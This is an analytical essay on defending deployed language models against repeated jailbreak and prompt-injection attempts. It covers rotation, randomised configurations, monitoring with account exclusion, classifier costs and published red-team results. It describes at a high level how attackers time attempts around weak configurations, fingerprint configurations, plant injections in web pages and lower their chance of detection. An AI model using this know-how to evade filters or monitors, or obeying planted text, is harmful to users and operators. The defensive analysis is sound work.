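The theory of streaming algorithms offers an answer for a simpler problem. A streaming algorithm processes a long series of data with little memory, for example to estimate how many different people have visited a website. Many such algorithms choose at random what to remember, and their accuracy is guaranteed only when the data do not depend on those choices. An attacker who sees each estimate before choosing the next piece of data can make the data depend on them. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack, which makes a classic algorithm give a badly wrong answer 99% of the time.

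One of their defences, called sketch switching, works as follows:

1. The operator runs several copies of the algorithm on the same data, each with its own random choices.
2. The operator publishes the estimate of one copy, and keeps publishing that number as long as the copy's newer estimates stay close to it.
3. When the estimate has moved too far, the operator publishes the new one, retires that copy and uses the next.

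The attacker learns nothing useful about the copy in use while the published number stays the same, and when the number changes, the attacker learns only about a copy that the operator has just retired.

The operator therefore needs about as many copies as the number of times the true answer can change noticeably, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the flip number. Suppose a count of distinct visitors can only rise, from one to a million, and the operator publishes a new number after each rise of 10%. That can happen about 145 times, so roughly that many copies are enough, however often the same visitors return. Later researchers reduced the requirement to about the square root of the flip number, apart from some smaller factors, by combining the copies' answers in a way that hides each copy's random choices. For some problems, no method can do much better.

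If the count can also fall, an attacker can push it up and down, and may force a change with every new piece of data. A language model is closer to this second case, because the attacker learns something new from nearly every reply. The guarantee doesn't carry over, but an operator can still rotate according to how much the attacker has learned. For example, the operator could change a filter's configuration after a certain number of refusals instead of every Monday. The operator would also have to limit refusals per account, since each change gives an attacker who has only one attack another chance for it to work.

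### Old weaknesses and weak versions

A new configuration may fail against an attack that the old one stopped. For example, an operator rewriting a system prompt may drop the sentence that blocked a known attack. Attackers can keep their old attacks and try all of them on each new version with little effort. If, for illustration, each version has a 5% chance of reopening an old weakness, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty versions will do so. The true figure will depend on how carefully the operator tests each version before using it.

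Attackers can also wait for the weakest version. In the test of markers around untrusted text, the weakest of the five versions of the instructions let 95% of attacks succeed. If an operator used each version for a week, an attacker could try a few requests every Monday and save the real attack for the week when the weakest version was in use.

An attacker who plants a prompt injection on a web page doesn't need to watch for a weak configuration. Suppose an agent reads the page once a day and the operator uses four configurations for a week each. Under three of them, the agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying the planted text at each reading, and under the fourth it has a 5% chance. Over the four weeks, the attack has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, almost all of it from the week with the weakest configuration. Keeping one of the better configurations throughout would have reduced the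 chance to 3%.

Rotation therefore makes sense only among configurations of similar strength. An operator with one clearly better configuration should keep using it until attackers show signs of learning to beat it.

### Giving each customer a different configuration

An operator can vary the configuration between customers instead of over time. This was one of the original reasons for randomising memory layouts. When many computers run the same program with the same flaw, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) can use the same attack on all of them. If the layouts differ, the worm has to search again on each machine. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on the 32-bit computers of the time this would slow worms only slightly, because each search was short.

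Changing the configuration could help more for AI agents that read planted text, because the attacker may get only one attempt a day against each agent. Suppose a thousand customers use the same kind of agent, and an attacker has a text that always works against one configuration and never against any other. The attacker's text is on a page that every agent reads once a day for 30 days.

| Arrangement | Agents hijacked |
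|---|---|
| All use the configuration the attacker prepared for | 1,000 |
| Twenty configurations, new draw for each reading | about 785 |
| Twenty configurations, one fixed for each customer | 50 |

In the last case, the other 950 agents could also warn the operator if their filters flagged the text. The attacker could respond by planting twenty texts, one for each configuration, but would have to prepare all of them and would cause more alarms.

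Diversity can also limit the damage when an attacker obtains one copy of a model. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) point out in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* that such an attacker could design small stickers that make the model misread a road scene. According to Amich and Eshete, the defence Song's team proposed makes several altered and retrained copies of a model, takes a majority vote among them and replaces them when the system is idle. If every car made its own copies, a sticker designed for one car might fail on the next.

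An operator could run two different configurations on the same input and compare the results. Evans and colleagues describe this for ordinary programs. The operator runs two copies of a program at memory addresses that never overlap, so an attack that needs a particular address can work on at most one of them. The other copy then behaves differently, which raises an alarm. The defence needs no secret, but it doubles the computation, and the copies must behave identically on harmless input. Language models rarely produce the same reply twice, so an operator might have to compare only the actions that two agents propose, such as sending a file to a particular person.

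All these arrangements assume that one attack beats only a few configurations. The 63 similar texts from the competition are a reason not to rely on that, because they beat models from different companies, which differed far more than two versions of one system prompt do. An attacker using their shared template might have needed to change only a few words from one model to the next.

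## What do these defences cost honest users and operators?

Even if a monitor has a low false positive rate, nearly everyone it flags can be honest, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

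Even if the monitor caught every attacker, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate would help far more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 90 honest users, or about one in 111,000.

False alarms also accumulate with repetition, as an attacker's chances do. If the monitor reviewed every account once a month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 119,000 honest users at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably flag fewer people but flag the same virologists and security researchers repeatedly.

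### Adding a more expensive check

The operator can run a more careful check on just the flagged accounts. Suppose this check confirms the alarm for 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest users. That leaves 81 attackers and about 100 honest users, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. If the careful check costs 1,000 times as much per account as the monitor, running it on just the 10,090 flagged accounts doubles the total cost.

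This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both tend to flag virology questions, the careful check might wrongly flag half of the honest users it examines. That would leave about 5,000 honest users flagged alongside the 81 attackers, so only 1.6% of the alarms would be correct.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage filter of this kind. The team, from Anthropic, built it to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

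1. A probe of the model's internal activity scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced the numbers it uses.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the reply together.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

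The probe can flag many harmless exchanges without disturbing users, who don't notice when an exchange goes to the classifier. The team tried the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's flags would have led to a refusal.

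Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the company's new filter adds about 1% to the computation for a model the size of Claude Opus 4.0. The original filter, from 2025, added 23.7% and refused 0.38% of requests.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Requests refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
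| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The probe's main benefit was to save computation. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the larger one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. A hundred exchanges therefore need as much computation as 33 + 10 = 43 runs of the larger classifier. With a probe that uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, they need about 5.5 runs' worth, roughly an eighth as much.

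The system with the probe refused more often than the two systems above it in the table, so the probe did not reduce refusals. There is also no good evidence that the probe made the system safer. Its jailbreak rate is based on one success in 198,000 attempts, and one success is too few to distinguish that rate from the others.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is a tenth of what Sun's team allowed for unrelated requests, and some of those refusals may have stopped real attacks. But a service that receives ten million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, and the refusals would not be spread evenly across types of request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

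Filters that cover more subjects affect more people. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 can pass questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, and Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. This is a share of sessions, not requests, and the user still gets an answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure.

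### Keeping conversations long enough to compare them

A stateful monitor has to keep earlier requests, and rereading them takes computation. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each of n equally long requests, it reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

requests in total. For 13 requests, the longest harmful task in DecomposedHarm, that is 91 readings, or seven times as many as a stateless monitor needs. For 100 requests it is 5,050, or about fifty times as many.

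Storage also conflicts with the zero-retention agreements that many businesses have, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. The following terms apply to organisations that connect their own software to the models, and come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention* as of autumn 2026.

| Arrangement | Storage of prompts and replies | Exceptions for safety |
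|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Longer if necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | None in monitoring logs | OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks |
| Anthropic, zero retention | None after the reply | Up to two years if an automated safety system flags the session |
| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days | Up to two years if flagged |

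Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models in June 2026, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as a search that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. But *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

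In September, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers while it prepared a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened for public testing in November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers using the new system still have to keep 30 days of prompts and replies, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations.

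OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns only the type and severity of a problem. Both systems limit who can read the conversations, but someone must still keep a copy.

Scans of stored conversations also have gaps that an attacker could use. If each scan covers only one customer's storage, it would miss a task split between several organisations. The scans also happen after the model has replied. If the storage holds only the last 30 days, an attacker who sends one part of a task every 31 days never has two parts stored at once. A four-part task would take 93 days, which might not deter a patient attacker.

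A false alarm can reduce someone's privacy. Under Anthropic's terms, the company can keep a flagged session for up to two years, even if it would otherwise have deleted it at once. If it kept the sessions of everyone flagged in the opening example, over 99% of the people affected would be honest.

An operator could store less by keeping only a suspicion score for each request and adding up the scores. Anthropic already keeps its safety classifiers' results even under zero-retention agreements, and a running total requires no other data. But in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, a running total did badly at detecting tasks split across requests. The monitors that did better reread the requests, so the operator would have to store the text, which customers least want kept.

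### Losing the savings from repeated text

Some randomised defences run the model several times for each request. SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt, needs about five times as much computation with five copies. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5 cents, and five copies cost 22.5 cents.

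Changing the wording of a system prompt needs no extra runs, but it can prevent caching. A language model's internal results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a service can reuse stored results only for the part of a new request that matches the start of an earlier one. If the first word is different, the service has to process everything again.

Agents rely heavily on caching because they resend their instructions and history at every step. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of reading cached text by 75%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that this lowers a typical bill by 25%, and some agents' bills by up to 45%. By that estimate, reading cached text made up about a third of a typical bill before the cut, and up to 60% for some agents.

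How much caching an operator loses depends on where in the input the random change appears. Suppose an agent calls the model 200 times, each time with 50,000 tokens of instructions and reference material. Input tokens normally cost $10 per million, and cached tokens cost a tenth of that. The table gives the cost of processing this input.

| What changes between calls | Cost of 200 calls |
|---|---|
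| Nothing | $10 |
| A random marker within the last 500 tokens | $11 |
| The whole text, drawn from 20 fixed versions | $19 |
| A new random marker at the very beginning | $100 |

An operator can keep most of the savings from prompt caching by putting the random part near the end of the prompt, or by drawing from a short list whose versions all stay in the cache. Long random markers around untrusted text need not cost much either, if the agent keeps the markers already in its history and draws new ones only for new text. An operator who rotates daily loses the cache only once a day. Switching models at every step would be more expensive, because one model cannot use another's cached results.

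Varying a filter leaves the main model's cache intact. Probes would take the least computation to vary. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter model with 4 billion parameters. An operator could switch between many probes with almost no extra computation, but this would help only if the probes missed different attacks, and the two that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did not.

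### Testing every version and tracing its faults

Each configuration in use needs its own tests, and three models, five system prompts and four filters make 60 configurations. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system that included the probe. The same effort on each of five configurations would take about 8,700 hours. Testing a new configuration this thoroughly every week for a year would take about 90,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people.

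Shorter tests would be cheaper but could miss serious weaknesses, since the one serious jailbreak in that system took 30 hours to find. The operator could test each component once instead of every combination, but that would miss interactions such as the extra wrongful refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed found when they combined safeguards.

Random choice also makes faults harder to reproduce. Suppose an operator draws one of 20 system prompts for each request, and one of them makes an agent mishandle 10% of a certain kind of request. An engineer who repeats a customer's failed request without knowing which prompt was in use has a one in 200 chance of seeing the fault. The engineer would need 139 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it, but only seven if the software had recorded which prompt it used.

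Such a record takes little space, but it must stay secret because an attacker could use it to learn which attacks beat which configurations. Under a zero-retention agreement, the operator would have the record but not the text of the request, which the customer would have to supply. Outside researchers have neither, so if they test a service twice and get different results, they cannot easily tell whether the model has changed or the service has drawn a different configuration.

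Choosing between versions at random makes it easier to notice that one is worse. Each version gets a random share of the traffic, so the operator can compare their complaint rates as in a controlled trial. But after a weekly rotation, a rise in complaints could come from the new configuration or from a change in what users were asking that week.

### Who loses an account by mistake?

Security researchers are especially likely to lose accounts by mistake, because testing a safeguard looks like attacking it. An operator can vet researchers in advance, but independent researchers and students may have no institution to vouch for them.

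Honest users can also lose their accounts because they share an internet connection with an attacker. A university, an office or a mobile network can put hundreds of people behind one network address. If each of the 90 attackers caught in the opening example shared an address with 200 honest users, closing every account at those addresses would remove 18,000 honest users' accounts, nearly twice as many as the monitor wrongly flagged. Sharing an address with an attacker is therefore a poor reason to close an account, though it is a reason to examine the account more closely.

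Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. Business customers who use Private Safety Processing can investigate an alert in their own records. If they disagree with a decision, they can choose to share the relevant conversations with OpenAI. A customer who appeals may therefore have to give up some of the privacy the system was meant to protect.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human reviewers are still useful for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, but that many regulated firms need those reviewers to be their own employees. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the alerts leave out the original prompts and replies, and the customer's staff cannot read the encrypted safety records directly. To check an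 alert, they would have to find the conversation in the firm's other records.

This arrangement suits a bank with a security team, but an organisation that opened its account to misuse the model would ignore the alert. Anthropic would then have to decide what to do without reading the conversations.

An individual user usually has no security team to argue their case. The operator, meanwhile, may face many appeals. If all 10,090 flagged users in the opening example appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 3,400 hours. Reinstating everyone who appealed would avoid that work and let only 90 attackers back in. An operator might accept this for spam, but probably not for biological weapons.

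### How an attacker could get someone else blocked

Any rule that punishes an account for suspicious activity gives attackers a way to harm its owner. Someone who steals a company's login details can send requests that are certain to trigger the filter, and the company may lose its access. Anthropic reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and it scans for signs of such theft. An operator that finds them can cancel the stolen login and issue a new one without closing the account.

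An attacker may be able to get a user's account closed without having the login details. If the user's agent reads a web page containing text that looks like a jailbreak, the filter may flag the account. Under a rule that closes accounts after three flags, a user whose agent checks that page every morning could lose the account on the third day. The operator can prevent this by counting flags on text the agent reads separately from flags on text the user types.

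Blocking the source of the text creates a similar problem. If an operator tells its agents to ignore any sender whose messages repeatedly trigger the filter, an attacker could send suspicious messages from a competitor's forged address, and the agents would then ignore the competitor's real messages. The operator should block a sender only if the mail system can confirm where the messages came from, and otherwise remove the suspicious messages one at a time.

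## How can the combined effect be calculated and tested?

An operator who uses monitoring, randomisation and rotation needs to know how much harder they make an attack together. A useful measure is the number of identities, such as accounts or email addresses, that an attacker uses up for each success. A small model is enough to estimate this number.

### Counting identities per success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. After each failure, the operator notices and excludes the identity with probability d. Otherwise the attacker tries again from the same identity, with the same chances as before. Let S be the chance that an identity succeeds before the operator excludes it. The identity can succeed at once, or fail unnoticed and start again, so

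S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Every new identity has the same chance, so the expected number of identities per success is the inverse:

1/S = 1 + d × (1 − p)/p

If p is 1% and d is 50%, S is about 2% and the attacker needs about 50 identities. The attacker fails 99 times on average before succeeding, and loses an identity in half of those failures. Exclusion doesn't change the average of 100 attempts per success, but it forces the attacker to spread the attempts over more identities.

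| Chance of success per attempt (p) | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 101 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 10.9 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| One in three | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Better filters and better monitoring reinforce each other. An operator who improves both tenfold, from p = 1% and d = 1% to p = 0.1% and d = 10%, raises the number of identities an attacker needs from 2 to 101. But monitoring that relies on failed attempts can't detect an attack that always works, because such an attack produces none.

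Operators may prefer to wait for several flags before excluding anyone. If exclusion comes only at the third flag, an attacker with p = 1% and d = 50% has a 5.8% chance of succeeding per identity and needs about 17 identities instead of 50. An honest user with a false positive rate of 0.1% would last 3,000 requests on average instead of 1,000, and a virologist with a rate of 5% would last 60 instead of 20. Waiting for the third flag therefore helps both attackers and honest users by a factor of about three.

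### How the defences complement each other

An attacker who has prepared privately against a fixed configuration may be in the bottom row of the table. Choosing the configuration at random moves that attacker up. In the earlier game with three filters, the prepared attack works one time in three, so with d = 50% the attacker needs an average of two identities per success. With twenty configurations, each vulnerable to a different attack, the average would be 10.5 identities.

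Rotation limits how long an attacker can reuse a working attack. Suppose an attacker spends 50 identities finding an attack that then works every time, and uses it 1,000 times before the configuration changes. Each harmful answer takes 0.05 identities. If the operator changes the configuration after 100 uses, each answer takes 0.5. But if half of all working attacks survive each change, a working attack lasts two periods on average, and the figure falls to 0.25. If 95% survive, it lasts 20 periods on average, and the figure falls to 0.025.

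Choosing configurations at random also makes a successful attack harder to reuse. If the attack works against only one of three configurations and the operator draws one for each request, two uses in three fail. With d = 50%, the attacker uses up one more identity per harmful answer on average, however easy the attack was to find.

### Where the model breaks

Forcing an attacker to use many identities does little if each one is nearly free. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence against model copying that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Getting past a phone check costs an average of $0.26 in the US, so 65 accounts would cost about $17.

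Attackers can also choose attempts whose failures look harmless. Suppose a blatant style of attack has p = 1% and d = 50%, while a cautious one has p = 0.2% and d = 5%. The cautious attacker needs 500 attempts per success instead of 100, but only 26 identities instead of 50. A test that used only the blatant style would overestimate the protection.

Rehearsing elsewhere raises p before the defender sees any attempts. When Jain and colleagues replayed finished attacks on other models, 12% worked. With d = 50%, an attacker with that success rate needs about five identities instead of about 50, because the earlier failures happened on a private copy, where the defender could not exclude the attacker.

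Random choice and rotation are less effective if an attacker can recognise the current configuration without attacking it. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) describes a cloud service that rotated among 27 combinations of web server, Python runtime (the program that runs Python code) and database. By timing the replies, an attacker could narrow the 27 possibilities to nine, or to three with very precise timing. If the attacker can beat one of the 27 and attacks only when the timing matches that one, then with d = 50% the number of identities needed falls from 14 to 5, or to 2 with the precise timing. The harmless requests used for timing would not count as failures. Language models might be easier to identify, because they differ in speed and writing style.

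### What a test should measure

A test of repeated attacks should report at least four things:

- attempts per success, including the attempts of attackers who gave up;
- cost per success, in accounts, computing and working time;
- how many attempts and successes the attacker gets before detection;
- how many honest users lose an answer or an account, including people who work on sensitive subjects.

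Leaving out attackers who gave up can make a defence look much weaker than it is. Suppose five attackers succeed after 20 attempts each, and five others stop after 200 attempts each without success. The successful attackers needed 20 attempts on average, but the whole group made 1,100 attempts for five successes, or 220 per success.

The attackers in the test should also know how the defence works, or at least be able to adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite prompt injections based only on the number of past successes, which is roughly what someone who plants text can observe. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, stopped all the stock attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, and one who knew might have done better.

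Harm to honest users is easiest to measure with harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. When asked to find injections in the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages. A small detector trained on other pages from the same collection flagged 1.35%. If the errors were independent, an agent that read twenty clean pages for one job would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm with Astra and a 24% chance with the small detector.

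In the same tests, some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but still followed it while carrying out a user's task. An operator therefore can't use a detection score in place of an attack success rate.

### A contest with 461,640 attempts

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) counted attempts in a public contest. The 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message its user had not asked for. They knew in general how each defence worked and learned which stages each email had passed, but couldn't see the assistant's reply.

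The defences included a text classifier, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads an email. Another defence put randomly generated markers around the emails. The table shows how many submissions successful teams made before their first success in the main phase, averaged over four levels of the game. The numbers after ± appear to be standard deviations. The last column covers one of those levels, in which teams attacked GPT-4o-mini and had to steal a figure from another email.

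| Defence | Submissions before first success | Teams that succeeded on one level |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 ± 426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 ± 519 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506 ± 948 | 32% |
| All defences together | not reported | 17% |

The judge made attacks much harder, but the averages don't show how much the number of attempts varied between teams. If every team had the same constant chance of success on each attempt, the standard deviation of the number of attempts would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier, it was almost five times the average, so a few teams must have needed far more attempts than most. Some later successes were quick because teams reused methods from other levels. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort required, especially for the judge, which stopped the most teams.

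In the main phase, the defences flagged about half of the emails that reached the assistant. If an operator had blocked the sender of every flagged email, and each defence had flagged emails at the same rate, 89 failures would have used up about 45 addresses and 506 failures about 250. These figures are rough because participants had no reason to avoid detection on attempts they expected to fail.

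In the same results, about 19% of the detected emails got the assistant to call its email tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Wording an email cautiously enough to get past a detector may therefore also make the assistant more likely to ignore it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a limit on how far an attacker can lower d without also lowering p.

After the main phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated the detectors and added a list that blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. In the second phase, nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This result is encouraging, but they changed too much at once to show which change helped.

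### Tests on accounts that nobody can ban

The contest did not penalise failed attempts, so it could not measure exclusion. Neither could the search against deployed classifiers by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that its researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

Banning accounts could have made that search much more expensive. The search took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5. If the classifier had blocked half of those queries and OpenAI had closed an account after every five blocks, the search would have used up 80,000 accounts. The accounts would have cost about $21,000 at $0.26 each, and opening so many would have been conspicuous.

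Testers have a good reason to avoid bans. Someone who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses, so the results become less reliable. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to include exclusion without actually closing accounts:

1. Testers attack the system from accounts that stay open, but the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned.
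2. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.
3. The developer adds that time to the testers' results for each ban.

If a tester spends 40 hours on a successful attack that would have got 50 accounts banned, and replacing each account takes two hours, the attack counts as 140 hours of work. Testers still have a reason to avoid bans, because each one worsens their score. The calculation assumes that the fiftieth account takes as long to open as the first, but the attacker might get faster with practice, or the operator might start to recognise the new accounts.

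Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for safeguards that the developer updates daily. A tester who finds a jailbreak in the morning could use it on every test question before the next update, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers a day. In their example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. A test of rotation could use the same rule.

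All of this is a proposal for a hypothetical developer and has not been carried out. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so testers examine the parts separately and combine the results. This can miss how the defences affect each other. For example, rotation might disable an attack that the testers had relied on, and frequent changes might make it harder for a monitor to recognise repeated attempts.

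No public test appears to combine random choice, monitoring with exclusion, and rotation on a language model. The email contest came closest, with its random markers, several detectors and one round of updates. Any overall figure for language models is therefore an estimate from separate experiments, like the ones above. Outside AI, *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) simulates a power grid whose operator picks changing configurations at random, while attackers learn from earlier measurements and try to evade detection.

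### Checks that do not depend on chance

Repetition helps an attacker only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero. Where ordinary program code can reliably rule out an outcome, p is zero for that outcome, and no number of attempts will produce it.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, including a login token, into a model's system prompt and used a language model as the attacker to try to extract them. The attacker wrote ten attacks per round and developed the most promising ones further. The table shows how many attacks it took before a reply revealed all or nearly all of the secret material.

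| Defence | Attacks before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a language model | about 390 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | about 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | about 840 |
| Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user | about 2,470 |
| Rules at both the start and the end of the system prompt | about 2,770 |
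| Checking the output in ordinary code | none |

The output check blocks any reply that contains pieces of the system prompt. No attack got past it in any run, whether it was used alone or with the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, but the six runs it describes, with 5,000 attacks each, would make 30,000.

The defences that relied on a model usually failed suddenly, after hundreds or thousands of attacks that revealed little or nothing. In the first 250 attacks, the rules at both ends of the prompt leaked only fragments. A short test would have made them look safe, and a constant p estimated from it would have been misleading.

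Combining the defences without the output check worked better than using them separately. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 produced replies that leaked something, but under the paper's scoring rules none of those replies can have contained a complete secret. The conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke therefore describes the individual defences more accurately than the combination.

The output check's perfect record is also partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Both the check and the scoring looked for exact pieces of text, so a reply that gave a secret in code, or spelled it out one letter at a time, could have passed the check without counting as a leak. The attacks were also single messages rather than conversations, and several members of the team work for a company that sells security testing.

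Above all, the task is unusually narrow because the operator knows in advance which text must not appear. An operator can't list all the harmful help a model might give with chemistry or hacking, because the model can express it in countless ways. The operator could also avoid the problem by keeping the secrets out of the prompt, as the paper recommends.

Code can do more for agents, because it can check an action before the agent carries it out. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested a check that permits only the actions a user's request calls for. In 156 attacks on each of two small models, the models proposed the attacker's action 64% and 84% of the time, but the action passed the check in only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks. On the larger model, markers combined with a language-model detector stopped every attack. None of these attacks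 adapted to the defence.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated attackers who could adapt over up to 25 attempts. The attackers always beat the defences that relied on a model, but beat the code only 8% of the time. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the simulation was built on the assumption that the model's defences weaken with each attempt, and the detector's results on the larger real model contradicted this.

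The simulation also included a human reviewer who had to approve risky actions. Without the code check, an attacker who controlled the model could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. A fixed limit on requests caps that risk. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 25 requests has a 93% chance of at least one approval. If the software refuses everything after the third request, the chance falls to 27%.

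Code checks can have mistakes too, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. A simple version of the check would have let through 18 of 33 variants of an attack, a more careful version 6, and the version tied to the user's request 1. Even a correct check tests only the action, not its content. If a user asks an agent to write a report, the code can confirm that the agent saves it in the right place, but not that the report is true.
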